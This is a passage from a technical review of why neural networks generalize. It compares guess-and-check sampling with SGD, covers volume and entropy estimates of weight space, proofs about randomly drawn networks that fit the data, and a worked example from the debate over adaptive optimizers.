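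Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD's bias, or more exactly to the combination of a wider network and gradient training, since widening the network didn't help guess and check. They also trained the narrowest LeNet on 400 images and found that it could fit all of them and still generalize well. Good weights therefore exist even in a very small network, but SGD doesn't find them when it has only a few training images. Peleg and Hein ask whether a different optimizer could find them, in which case some of the advantage of large networks would be due to SGD's limitations.

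Depth reduced the margins of the networks found by both SGD and guess and check. On CIFAR-10 and the harder MNIST pair, it also lowered the accuracy of both methods, so Peleg and Hein attribute the drop to the architecture. The deeper LeNets had up to 24 times as many weights, but this is an unlikely explanation, because a 163-fold increase through width did not hurt guess and check. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general. Deep networks often do well with more data, and they suspect the same would be true of guess and check, although running it with more data is infeasible.

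Neither trend holds for every model. In matrix factorization, Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth, while Pakman and colleagues found that width usually helped random sampling in networks with two-valued weights.

### How much of the 2023 claim survives

Always guessing the same digit would give an error rate of about 50% on zeros and sevens. Guess and check lowers it to about 17% without any gradients, and well-initialized SGD lowers it to 3.7%. The first improvement is larger in percentage points, 33 against 13, but the second is larger proportionally. SGD removes almost four-fifths of the remaining errors, while guess and check removes about two-thirds of the original ones. Whether SGD's contribution looks secondary therefore depends on which measure is used.

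The finding that randomly sampled networks that fit the training data generalize far better than chance therefore still holds, and it supports an architectural bias. The closer match with SGD does not hold, because it depended on initial weights that stopped SGD early, or on comparing only networks with similar normalized losses. Peleg and Hein did not repeat the experiments with pattern search and random greedy search, so those experiments are still evidence that other step-by-step methods can do about as well as SGD, at least for small training sets.

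Chiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They had already conceded in their slides that SGD would do better without the bins, and had listed as future work whether the volume effect exists with larger training sets. The two groups therefore agree on more of the data than their conclusions suggest, and differ mainly on whether a fair comparison should hold the margin fixed. Holding it fixed makes sense for testing whether networks with the same margin generalize equally well, but it is misleading for measuring what SGD contributes in practice, because ordinary training has no step that discards the networks with the widest margins.

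Both sets of experiments also used very easy tasks. A network can learn to tell a zero from a seven fairly well from a few images. An architecture's preference for simple functions may be less useful when the classes are harder to separate.

### Why guessing cannot scale

If random networks did no better than coin tosses, guess and check would need 2ⁿ draws on average to fit n two-class images. That is 65,536 draws for 16 images, or about 131 million to collect 2,000 networks that fit them. SGD needs 480 steps per network in the same experiment. For 128 images the average would be 3.4 × 10³⁸ draws, which would take about 10²² years at a billion draws per second.

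Peleg and Hein did find random networks that fitted 128 zeros and sevens, so the true probability must be far higher than the coin-toss baseline. The chance of fitting all n images can be written as a product:

P(fit n images) = p₀ × p₁ × … × pₙ₋₁

Here pₖ is the chance that a random network that fits the first k images also gets the next one right. This is the accuracy of guess and check on that image after training on k images. The better the method generalizes, the fewer extra draws it needs for each additional image. If pₖ stays at 0.9, 100 more images multiply the expected number of draws by about 38,000, compared with 10³⁰ for the coin-toss baseline.

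The product also links two of the findings about depth. Deeper networks were less accurate on new images and less likely to fit the training images by chance. Lower accuracy at each step implies a lower chance of fitting the whole set, so the second finding is not independent confirmation of the first.

For very small training sets, the coin-toss baseline can overestimate the chance that a random network fits the data. Random networks often give every image the same label, and such a network cannot fit a training set that contains both classes.

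Good generalization slows the growth in the number of draws needed but doesn't stop it. For the full MNIST training set of 60,000 images, guess and check would need about 10²⁶² draws if every pₖ were 0.99, and still about 10²⁶ if every pₖ were 0.999. Adding classes makes the early images harder to fit. With ten equally likely classes, blind guessing fits 30 images once in 10³⁰ tries. For larger training sets, researchers therefore have to estimate the volume of fitting weights by other means, as Pakman and colleagues did.

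## Measuring the volume of good and bad solutions

Guessing is also too slow for physicists estimating how many arrangements of a material's atoms have a very low energy, so they have developed other ways to measure such small volumes. Two groups have applied these methods to neural networks, with conflicting results. In one set of experiments, typical networks with a low training loss generalized at least as well as networks trained with SGD. In the other, networks trained with gradients generalized clearly better than typical ones.

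### The Wang-Landau algorithm

The density of states g(A, Q) is the volume of weight space in which a network has training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. If each weight can take only two values, g is the number of weight settings with those accuracies. When A is 100%, guess and check would most often give the test accuracy Q with the largest g.

The Wang-Landau algorithm estimates g with a random walk through weight space. As Pakman and colleagues describe it, the walk starts with an estimate of g = 1 for every pair of accuracies and a factor f of about 2.718. It then repeats these steps:

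1. Change a few weights at random and calculate the new accuracies.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(old)/g(new)), using the current estimates. Otherwise keep the old weights.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by f, and add one to that pair's count in a histogram.
4. When the histogram is nearly flat (for example, when every count is at least 80% of the average), replace f with its square root and reset the counts.

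At first the walk mostly visits common pairs of accuracies, but every visit raises the estimate for that pair and makes the walk less likely to return to it. The visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true volumes. The walk ends when f is very close to 1.

For example, in the earlier model with three factors, 19 of the 27 settings give w = 0, 4 give w = 1 and 4 give w = −1. An ordinary random walk would therefore spend 70% of its time at zero. Once the estimates are in the ratio 19:4:4, a proposed move from w = 1 to w = 0 succeeds only 4 times in 19, while the reverse move always succeeds. The walk then spends a third of its time at each value.

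The method can reach rare networks because it works with the logarithm of g. If one network in 10⁴⁰ fits the data, guess and check needs about 10⁴⁰ draws. But the natural logarithms of the volume of fitting networks and the total volume differ by only about 92, and each early visit changes an estimate's logarithm by 1. The walk must still pass through intermediate accuracies to reach the rare networks, which can take a very long time. The method also needs the test labels at every step, so it can measure volumes but isn't a practical way to train.

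### Typical networks that did better than SGD

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026) adapted the algorithm to continuous weights. The weights move like particles in a molecular simulation, and the current density estimate steers them away from combinations of training loss and test performance that they have already visited often. Because volumes in an unbounded weight space can be infinite, the team kept the weights inside a box, which therefore acts as the prior.

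Yang and colleagues measured the Boltzmann entropy, the logarithm of the volume, on four kinds of task: arithmetic, tabular data, image recognition and language modeling. At low training loss, the highest-entropy networks, which a random draw would most likely give, generally did better than conventionally trained ones. They call this the high-entropy advantage. On MNIST, with a 362-weight network, 250 training images and a training loss of 0.04, the highest-entropy networks classified about 76% of test images correctly, compared with about 68% for networks trained with SGD.

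If this result held generally, the architecture's prior would be enough to explain good generalization, and SGD would make generalization slightly worse. But the advantage was smaller in wider networks. In a regression task on spiral data, where the baseline optimizer was Adam, it faded at a width of 1,000.

The MNIST baseline may also have been too weak. SGD did best with batches of four images, the smallest size tried, so smaller batches might have done even better. If SGD normally reaches a lower training loss than a typical network that fits the data, comparing networks at the same loss can also hide an advantage of SGD, as in the guess-and-check dispute.

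### A gap that shrinks with more data

Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights were either 1 or −1. Their base model had one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, with 75,958 weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had 151,862 weights. They trained each network on 30, 300 or 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST.

To save time, they ran four or six random walks in parallel, each covering part of the range of accuracies, and let neighboring walks exchange networks. Each step flipped three to nine weights. With 300 or 600 images, a walk still needed 412 to 969 million steps, and the longest run took almost four weeks.

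For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, a method that keeps a real-valued copy of each weight for gradient updates but uses only its sign to compute the output. One version used the full training set at every step and the other used mini-batches, both with Adam. The table shows how many percentage points higher each version's test accuracy was than the test accuracy at the peak of the density of states.

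| Data and network | Full-batch gain with 30, 300 and 600 images | Mini-batch gain with 30, 300 and 600 images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 |
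| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 |

Every gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30, but four of the twelve gaps grew between 300 and 600 images. The largest increase, from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper network on MNIST, may be noise, because the reported uncertainties for gradient training were 5.8 and 4.3 points. At 600 images, gradient training still led by 5 to 14 points, and the experiments do not show whether the gap would eventually close.

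Measuring the gap in percentage points also makes the trend look stronger than it is, because some narrowing is unavoidable as both methods approach 100% accuracy. With 30 MNIST images, the typical base network misclassified 71.5% of test images and the full-batch network 41.3%, a ratio of 1.7. With 600 images, the error rates were 25.0% and 11.5%, a ratio of 2.2. By this ratio, full-batch training's advantage grew for all three networks on MNIST but shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

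Pakman and colleagues also found that the peak of the density became sharper with more data, so typical networks became more alike in accuracy, and networks that were better than the peak by a fixed number of points became rarer. They measured the density only over a range of 10 percentage points around the peak. In most of the full-batch comparisons, the trained network's average accuracy lay outside that range, so the measurements do not show how much volume networks that good occupy.

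Mini-batch noise is an unlikely source of the advantage, since full-batch training did better in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The remaining possible sources are the gradient steps themselves, the starting point, and the way BinaryConnect handles two-valued weights.

### Whether the amount of data explains the disagreement

Pakman and colleagues proposed that their result reconciles the earlier findings. In their account, Peleg and Hein found a large advantage for SGD because they used at most 32 images in most experiments, while Yang and colleagues found none because they used much more data.

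The MNIST experiments do not fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues used 250 images, fewer than the 300 that Pakman and colleagues used when they found gradient training ahead by 6.5 to 16.6 points. Something other than the number of images must have reversed the result.

One possible explanation is the amount of data per weight. Yang and colleagues' network had about 1.4 weights per image, while the base model in the other study had 253 weights per image with 300 images and 127 with 600. These ratios are only roughly comparable, because a two-valued weight can store much less information than a real-valued one. Still, with only 1.4 weights per image, the data restrict the possible solutions much more, which leaves the optimizer less choice.

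Width is another possibility. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network helped SGD but not guess and check, so SGD should have its smallest advantage in very narrow networks. Yang and colleagues' finding that the high-entropy advantage shrinks with width is consistent with this. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, the wider model had a larger gap than the base model in 8 of 12 comparisons, but this is weak support at best because they only doubled the width of one layer.

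Differences in tuning and in how the networks were compared could also contribute to the disagreement between the two studies. Yang and colleagues compared networks at a fixed training loss, while Pakman and colleagues compared networks that classified every training image correctly. The trend with training-set size within each of Pakman and colleagues' networks is good evidence that more data can narrow the gap in percentage points. To explain the disagreement, an experiment would have to vary width and training-set size separately in the same real-valued network, with a well-tuned optimizer.

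### The volume around one trained network

For larger networks, researchers can estimate the volume around a single solution. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and move its weights in a straight line until its behavior changes by more than a set amount. Doing this in every direction traces out a region around the network. The network's local volume is the probability that a random initialization would fall inside this region.

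They mostly measured the change in behavior with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two networks give to each possible output. With the divergence limited to 0.01 nats (a unit of information), they estimated that Pythia 31M, a small language model, has a local volume of one in 10^(360 million), or about one in 10^12 per weight.

Volume estimates from random directions are usually far too low. The volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance to the edge in a random direction and n is the number of weights, so a few very long directions can account for almost all of it. Suppose a region is an ellipsoid with 1,000 semi-axes, 500 of length 1 and 500 of length 10. Its volume is 10⁵⁰⁰ times that of a ball of radius 1, but in a typical random direction r is about 1.4, which gives a ratio of only 10¹⁴⁸. Scherlis and Belrose reduced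 the error by sampling flat directions more often, using the averages of squared gradients that Adam stores. Large overestimates are very unlikely with this method, so they treated larger estimates as more accurate. They still do not know how close their estimates are to the true volume.

To test whether good solutions have larger local volumes, Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each on CIFAR-10. One had a "poisoned" objective that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. After training, the poisoned network generalized worse and had a smaller local volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. For much of training, however, it had the larger volume, which they attribute to the poisoned objective slowing its learning. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's losses on the validation images and the poison set began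 to diverge strongly.

Local volume also shrank as Pythia learned. A large local volume is therefore not a sign of quality in itself, because a network that has learned little can also have one. Comparing local volumes is useful only between networks that fit the training data about equally well.

One number cannot describe the shape of such a region. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (Bae and Jeong, 2026) estimates how the volume of low-loss weights changes with distance from a trained network, using networks with about 2,500 weights and training sets of 512 examples. Close to the trained network, the volume shrank more sharply when examples close to each other more often had different labels. Farther out, it changed at nearly the same rate for all the synthetic datasets. Randomizing the labels of MNIST images strengthened the effect near the trained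 network. The volume of low-loss weights around a solution therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian models, studies how fast this kind of volume shrinks. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within c of the minimum. As c approaches zero, V(c) usually shrinks like

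V(c) ∼ c^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose a model stores one weight as w = u² and its loss is (u² − y)². If y = 1, the loss near u = 1 is about 4(u − 1)², so the range of values of u with loss below c is proportional to c^(1/2), and λ = 1/2. If y = 0, the loss is u⁴, so the range is proportional to c^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. Making c 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10.

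More training data has much the same effect as a smaller c, so as the data grows, a Bayesian posterior increasingly favors regions with a low λ among those that fit equally well. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) describes this as an Occam-like pressure toward simpler solutions. The result applies to SGD only to the extent that SGD samples from a distribution similar to the posterior.

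The learning coefficient and local volume can rank two solutions differently. If one region has volume c^(1/2) at tolerance c and another has volume 0.001 × c^(1/4), the second has the lower learning coefficient. But the second is 100 times smaller than the first at c = 10⁻⁴, and becomes larger only when c falls below 10⁻¹². Scherlis and Belrose measured the volume itself because they wanted to compare unrelated networks at realistic tolerances.

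Scherlis and Belrose found that, for small tolerances c, Pythia's local volume shrank roughly like c^(n/2), where n is the number of parameters. This is how volume shrinks at the bottom of an ordinary bowl with no flat directions. Earlier studies of the learning coefficient had found smaller exponents. Scherlis and Belrose suspect their result differs because they used KL divergence instead of training loss, or because the Gaussian distribution of initial weights limits how much volume a flat direction can add.

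### One region and the total volume

Local volume cannot show whether most weight settings that fit the data generalize well. Suppose good solutions form one region of volume 1,000 and bad solutions form a million separate regions of volume 1 each. The good region is 1,000 times larger than any bad one, but guess and check would return a bad solution 99.9% of the time. Similarly, complex functions can have more total probability under the prior than simple ones, even if each simple function is more probable than each complex one.

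The poisoned-network experiment compares the volumes of individual regions, while the density of states measures total volume. Pakman and colleagues define the volume hypothesis in terms of total volume, and note that other researchers use the name for claims about the size of low-loss regions. Calculating the total from the sizes of individual regions requires knowing how many regions there are. Some regions are copies that compute the same function. For example, reordering the 64 hidden neurons in the base model's fully connected layer gives up to 64!, or about 10⁸⁹, equivalent weight settings. These copies matter little in comparisons within one architecture, because good and bad solutions usually have the same number of them.

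The total volume of a function includes all the rescaled versions of the network that complicate measures of flatness, while the local volume around one of them can change with the scaling. Neither quantity gives the probability that training ends at a particular function. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating this probability directly, by measuring the region around an initialization from which training leads to the same behavior.

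### Entropy in grokking and forgetting

In grokking, gradient training first finds a solution that generalizes badly and only later finds one that generalizes well. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare this to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass. The training loss corresponds to energy, memorization to the rapid cooling, and the later improvement to the slow relaxation of the glass into a more stable state. Using the same entropy methods as the earlier work, they found a larger high-entropy advantage. They also built an experimental optimizer, WanD, that uses the Wang-Landau method to search for high-entropy solutions. It removed the delay in generalization and found solutions that generalized well despite large weights, which contradicts explanations of grokking based only on shrinking weights.

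In this account, the solution that generalizes occupies a larger volume of weight space, but the optimizer delays reaching it. *How to explain grokking* (2024) gives a similar explanation, in which the weights wander randomly from narrow ravines into a wide valley. But Kumar and colleagues also observed grokking with plain gradient descent, so random exploration cannot be necessary in every case, even if large-volume solutions generalize better.

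Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *The Grokked Illusion*, looked for differences between equally accurate solutions. They trained a one-layer transformer with about 215,000 weights to add numbers modulo 67, using half of the possible pairs. One network came from AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and the other from Wang-Landau sampling. Both had 100% test accuracy and the same overall weight norm. The team then used AdamW to train each network on the original data plus 500 examples with random labels.

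Test accuracy on the original task fell to about 75% for the AdamW network and 95% for the high-entropy one. When the new examples followed the same kind of addition rule with modulus 37, accuracy on the original task was about 97% and 100%, respectively. The team repeated the second stage with ten random seeds but used only one starting network of each kind. The starting networks also had different training losses, about 0.14 for AdamW and 0.37 for high-entropy, so entropy may not be the only cause of the accuracy gap.

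The team explains this by saying that the high-entropy network sits in a larger basin and can move farther without losing what it has learned. Its weights did move farther in most layers. But high entropy means many weight settings have the same loss and accuracy, and these could be spread over many small basins. The team did not measure either basin's size.

The experiment shows how far a trained network's weights can be from typical ones. The transformer's attention query matrix had an effective rank of about 2 after training with AdamW and about 97 in the high-entropy network. Strong explicit weight decay may account for part of this difference, so the difference doesn't measure implicit bias alone. The experiment also shows that a typical network can generalize perfectly with about 96 weights per training example, on a task with a simple exact rule and with the weight norm held at a value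 known to favor generalization. Volume can therefore favor good solutions even without a low ratio of weights to data.

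## Proofs about randomly drawn networks that fit the data

Researchers can measure volumes only for particular networks and datasets. Proofs can cover networks of any size, but they require an assumption about how the labels were generated. The positive results assume that a much smaller network could have produced the labels.

### Guess and check as a search through a list

If a random network computes the target function with probability p, it takes about 1/p draws, on average, to find a network that is exactly right. Guess and check stops there at the latest, because the target function fits every training set. In effect, it picks the first network that fits from a list of about 1/p candidates, and the list does not depend on the training data.

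A candidate that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of new inputs fits n independent training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The expected number of bad candidates that fit is therefore at most about e^(−εn)/p, which becomes small once n is well above log(1/p)/ε. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

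n > [log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)] / ε

The second term allows for an unlucky training set or an unusually long search. If p is 10⁻³⁰, about 1,600 examples guarantee an error below 5% with 95% probability.

The same argument gives a version of the volume hypothesis. For most training sets, the share of the fitting volume occupied by networks with error above ε shrinks exponentially as n grows.

### Counting the copies of a small network

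The bound is useful only if p is much larger than one divided by the number of possible weight settings. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with functions described by strings of bits, where any bits after the first end marker have no effect. A function with a 20-bit description then has a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, whether the strings are 100 or a million bits long. If the strings could not contain unused bits, all descriptions would be equally likely, regardless of length.

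The earlier argument about simplicity bias showed that probable functions must be simple. This one shows the other direction, that a function is probable if a small network can compute it.

Spare neurons in a large network act like the unused bits. Suppose each weight and bias can take one of Q values, including zero, and a small "teacher" network with the same number of layers produced the labels. The large network copies the teacher if some neurons in each layer have the teacher's weights and biases, and every connection from a spare neuron to a copied one is zero. All other weights and biases can take any value, because they affect only the spare neurons. If c weights and biases must have specific values, p is at least Q^(−c).

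Fewer constraints are needed if each neuron multiplies its input by an adjustable number, as in some common normalization methods. Setting a spare neuron's multiplier and bias to zero switches the neuron off, whatever its other weights are.

For example, a network might have 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and one output, with four possible values for each weight, while the teacher has only 10 neurons in each hidden layer. In the plain network, a copy of the teacher fixes 210 values in the first layer, 10,010 in the second and 1,001 in the output layer. The table shows how many examples guarantee an error of at most 10% with 95% probability.

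| What the bound counts | Number of values | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight and bias in the large network | 1,023,001 | 14 million |
| Values that a copy fixes, plain network | 11,221 | 156,000 |
| Values that a copy fixes, network with multipliers | 4,312 | 60,000 |
| Every weight and bias in the teacher, if its size is known | 331 | 4,600 |

Random sampling gives most of the benefit of a small network without requiring anyone to find the teacher or know its size. But even with multipliers, it needs 13 times as much data as a search restricted to networks of the teacher's size.

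Buzaglo and colleagues also calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the test errors of real image classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For ResNet-18, with an error of about 30%, the teacher would have to have one-eighth as many channels per layer, or about 241,000 weights. For ResNet-50, with an error of 25%, it would have to have one-twentieth as many, or about 159,000 weights. Nobody knows whether networks that small can label ImageNet perfectly, and ordinary training might not find them even if they exist. The theorem also covers only two-class problems, so these figures are only a plausibility check and don't explain why ResNets generalize.

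### Fitting wrong labels

A small teacher cannot fit labels that contain random mistakes. One solution is to stop guess and check before it reaches a perfect fit, but in Buzaglo and colleagues' proof the amount of data needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, kept the requirement of a perfect fit and studied how much harm it does. In their networks, every connection weight and neuron output is 0 or 1.

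Suppose a fraction r of the labels is wrong. To show that enough networks fit the data, Harel and colleagues place two small networks side by side inside the large one. One is the teacher, and the other outputs 1 on exactly the training examples with wrong labels. The last layers reverse the teacher's answer whenever the second network outputs 1. Specifying which of the n labels are wrong takes about nH(r) bits, where

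H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

and they proved that a network with only slightly more than that many one-bit weights can store this information.

The list argument then gives a rough version of their bound. A random network fits all the labels with probability of about 2^(−nH(r)) or more, so the list has up to 2^(nH(r)) candidates. A candidate that disagrees with a fraction E of new noisy labels fits the training set with probability (1 − E)ⁿ. For large n, the list is unlikely to contain such a candidate that fits unless E is at most

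1 − 2^(−H(r))

For r = 10%, this is 28%. It holds even if the mistakes are concentrated on certain kinds of input.

Harel and colleagues proved that if the mistakes are independent of the input, E is close to 2r(1 − r), or 18% for r = 10%. This is the rate at which two sets of labels disagree when each contains 10% of independent mistakes. The network's error against the correct labels is therefore about 10%. Fitting the wrong labels increases the error in proportion to their number, a pattern known as tempered overfitting.

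The proof requires binary inputs, at least 16 layers, and layers with more than about n^(3/4) neurons, where n is the number of examples. The error can differ from 2r(1 − r) by an amount that depends on the square root of the ratio of neurons to examples. With a million examples, n^(3/4) is about 32,000. If all 15 hidden layers are that wide, the square root is 0.69, before constants and logarithms make it larger. The theorem is therefore informative only for far larger datasets.

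### Continuous weights

With continuous weights, exact copies of a teacher have zero volume, so counting them no longer works. Buzaglo and colleagues handled two-layer networks by assuming a minimum angle between the training inputs and the teacher's decision boundaries. But for Gaussian inputs, they found that this angle was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the result was no better than the one for discrete weights.

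Madhow and Wang proved a result for ReLU networks of any depth, with weights drawn uniformly from [−M, M] among those that fit every training label to within a tolerance τ. Apart from constants and logarithms, the probability that such a network is off by more than τ on a new input is at most

wdWD / n

- w and d are the width and depth of a small network that stays within τ/2 of the target on every possible input.
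- W and D are the width and depth of the large network.
- n is the number of training examples.

The bound holds for every small network that meets the first condition, so the best available one sets the guarantee.

In the proof, each copied weight can vary within a narrow interval around its original value. Spare neurons get very small weights from the copied neurons and biases close to −M. The ReLU therefore sets their output to zero, which leaves their outgoing weights free. Roughly wW weights in each of the D layers must lie in narrow intervals. The factor d appears because each layer of the small network can amplify an error from the layer before, so in the worst case the intervals must shrink exponentially with d.

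These near-copies give a lower limit on the volume of all the weights that fit the training data. Weights with an error above t fit the data with probability at most e^(−tn), so the average volume of such bad fits is limited. Bad fits become a negligible share of all fits once tn is larger than wdWD times the hidden factors.

Those factors can be large. With w = 5, d = 2, W = 100 and D = 10, wdWD is 10,000, while the large network has about 91,000 weights. But for a single input between −1 and 1, with M = 1 and τ = 0.001, the theorem's explicit logarithms raise the required number of examples to about 290,000, not counting another constant. Bounds based on the size of the whole network also have hidden factors, so the result still improves how the error depends on width, but the guarantee applies only when there are many examples.

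Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change m of the labels by a limited amount. The rate becomes W(wD + m)d/n, because the small network must also produce a narrow spike at each changed example, and together these spikes take about m/D extra neurons per layer. If a fixed fraction r of the labels is wrong, the theorem's upper bound on the error is at least of order Wr. For a width of 100 and 1% wrong labels, Wr is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Harel and colleagues' limit of 2r(1 − r) does not grow with width, but it applies only to binary weights and random label mistakes.

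Another extension covers targets that no ReLU network can match everywhere, such as a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary. The small network may then be wrong on a set of inputs with low probability. For a single straight boundary, the rate is of order WD/n.

### Width in matrix factorization

In the matrix problems described earlier, gradient descent from small initial weights tends to find low-rank solutions. Alexander and colleagues asked whether guess and check would find them too. They modeled the unknown matrix as a product of d factors of width k, with or without an activation function between them, and fit it to n weighted sums of its entries. They tested it only on weighted sums perpendicular to all the training ones, so a perfect fit to the training data does not by itself determine any test answer.

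They proved that, as k goes to infinity, guess and check becomes no more likely to reach a given test loss than a single random draw that ignores the training data. With Gaussian weights, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. The result holds for a wide range of symmetric weight distributions and for odd activation functions, meaning those with σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as tanh or the identity.

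The proof uses the same kind of Gaussian limit as the earlier results for infinitely wide networks. As k grows, the entries of the product behave more and more like independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, whatever the product's depth. Weighted sums of such numbers are independent when their weight vectors are perpendicular, so knowing the training sums gives no information about the test sums.

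A 2 × 2 matrix of ones shows how the information disappears. Suppose the training data contain three of its entries. If the matrix has rank one, the fourth entry must also be 1. Suppose instead that the matrix is the product of two random Gaussian factors of width k, scaled so that each entry of the product has variance 1. The product of all four entries is then exactly 1/k on average. A rough calculation for large k shows that, when the first three entries equal 1, the fourth also averages about 1/k, with a spread of about 1. At k = 100, guess and check therefore fills in the missing entry almost at random, with an average of about 0.01.

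For comparison, Alexander and colleagues cite an existing proof that gradient descent succeeds on two linear factors with probability approaching 1 as the width grows. The proof assumes that the measurements satisfy a restricted isometry property, meaning they nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Alexander and colleagues believe the two theorems together give the first proven case in which guess and check does worse than gradient descent.

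The two methods use different weight distributions, however. The gradient descent proof needs a starting variance below about k^(−27/2) (3 × 10⁻¹⁴ at k = 10), before the usual scaling by width. The guess-and-check theorem keeps this variance fixed as k grows. The advantage is therefore proven only for gradient descent combined with a tiny initialization. The theorem also fixes how closely guess and check must fit the training data, which leaves open whether guess and check would do better with a stricter requirement at each width.

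In experiments on rank-one 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements, guess and check fell to chance level as the factors got wider, while gradient descent did well at every width. The same pattern appeared with leaky ReLU, which the theorem does not cover, although gradient descent did less well there than with tanh or no activation.

### Depth in matrix factorization

Increasing the depth has the opposite effect. For d linear factors with Gaussian weights, scaled so that their product has norm 1, Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check recovers a rank-one matrix of norm 1 with a failure probability of order 1/d. Recovery here means that the test loss is at most a constant times the allowed training loss. The theorem again assumes restricted isometry.

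The reason is that products of random matrices tend towards low rank, as noted earlier. If each factor doubled the ratio between the two largest singular values, ten factors would multiply it by about 1,000. After rescaling, a deep product is therefore very close to rank one before any data are used. The difference between two rank-one matrices has rank at most two, and restricted isometry ensures that any large difference of such low rank would noticeably change the measurements. So a nearly rank-one product that fits the measurements must be close to the true matrix.

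The target has exactly the form that the deep prior favors. The theorem does not cover rank-two targets, which very deep random products rarely come close to. Buzaglo and colleagues found a similar effect of depth in a small experiment with diagonal linear networks, where only one input mattered. Random solutions generalized little better at depth 2 or 3 than at depth 1, but clearly better at larger depths.

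### Why the theorems are compatible

The positive theorems require more data as the network gets wider. In the numerical example, 60,000 examples guarantee an error of at most 10% for the network with multipliers. If its hidden layers grow from 1,000 to 10,000 neurons, the same 60,000 examples guarantee only an error of at most 93%, which is useless for a yes-or-no question. Madhow and Wang's rate also rises in proportion to W. Alexander and colleagues' negative theorem keeps n fixed and lets the width go to infinity, so it applies to networks for which the positive bounds guarantee nothing.

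Adding data cannot make the two cases match in matrix factorization. In a 5 × 5 matrix, 25 independent measurements determine every entry, so entries remain to be predicted only when n is below 25. A bound that requires n to exceed the width therefore never applies to factors wider than 25. The tests also differ. In the positive theorems, the test inputs are drawn from the same distribution as the training data, while in the negative theorem, the test covers only directions absent from the training data.

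The positive theorems are also consistent with experiments in which widening LeNet barely changed the accuracy of guess and check, because a weaker guarantee does not imply a larger error. The depth theorem differs from the LeNet results, where depth did not help, but it concerns linear networks with a rank-one target.

### What separates the theorems from practical networks

Nobody has shown that the small teacher assumed by the positive bounds exists for real tasks. If the smallest network that can label photographs or continue text correctly is very large, these bounds may require more data than anyone has. Their proofs also rely on particular ways of switching off spare neurons. Buzaglo and colleagues expect their argument to extend to attention layers with redundant heads, but only without layer normalization, which most language models use. The negative theorem does not cover ordinary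 ReLU, and the depth theorem covers only linear activations.

The guess-and-check theorems don't describe the weights that SGD reaches. Buzaglo and colleagues note that, when their bound applies, an algorithm that generalizes badly must often return weights from an exponentially small share of those that fit the data. SGD could do this, because neither its starting distribution nor its path has to favor regions of weight space in proportion to their volume. It could also favor a small set of solutions that generalize unusually well, as it did in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

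## Changing the optimizer while keeping the architecture

Ordinary networks are too large for guess and check, so researchers usually measure the optimizer's influence by training the same architecture with several optimizers.

### The dispute over adaptive methods

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) reports that networks trained with adaptive methods such as Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp do worse on new data than networks trained with SGD, even when they fit the training data better. The paper also gives a classification problem that SGD solves perfectly, while the adaptive methods misclassify nearly half of new examples.

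A small problem of this kind has 60 positive and 40 negative training examples. Feature 1 equals the label, which is 1 or −1. Features 2 and 3 are always 1, so they don't help predict the label. Each positive example also has one private feature, which is 1 for that example and 0 for all others, and each negative example has five. New examples have their own private features, whose weights are still zero after training.

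Sign descent, which Adam resembles, fits the training data perfectly after moving every weight by one unit. Each positive training example then has an output of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and each negative one has an output of −1 + 1 + 1 − 5 = −4. But a new negative example has an output of −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the classifier gets every new negative example wrong. Gradient descent on the squared error gives feature 1 a weight of 0.97 and features 2 and 3 weights of only 0.01, because features 2 and 3 agree with the label in 60 examples and disagree in 40. The resulting classifier gets all new examples right.

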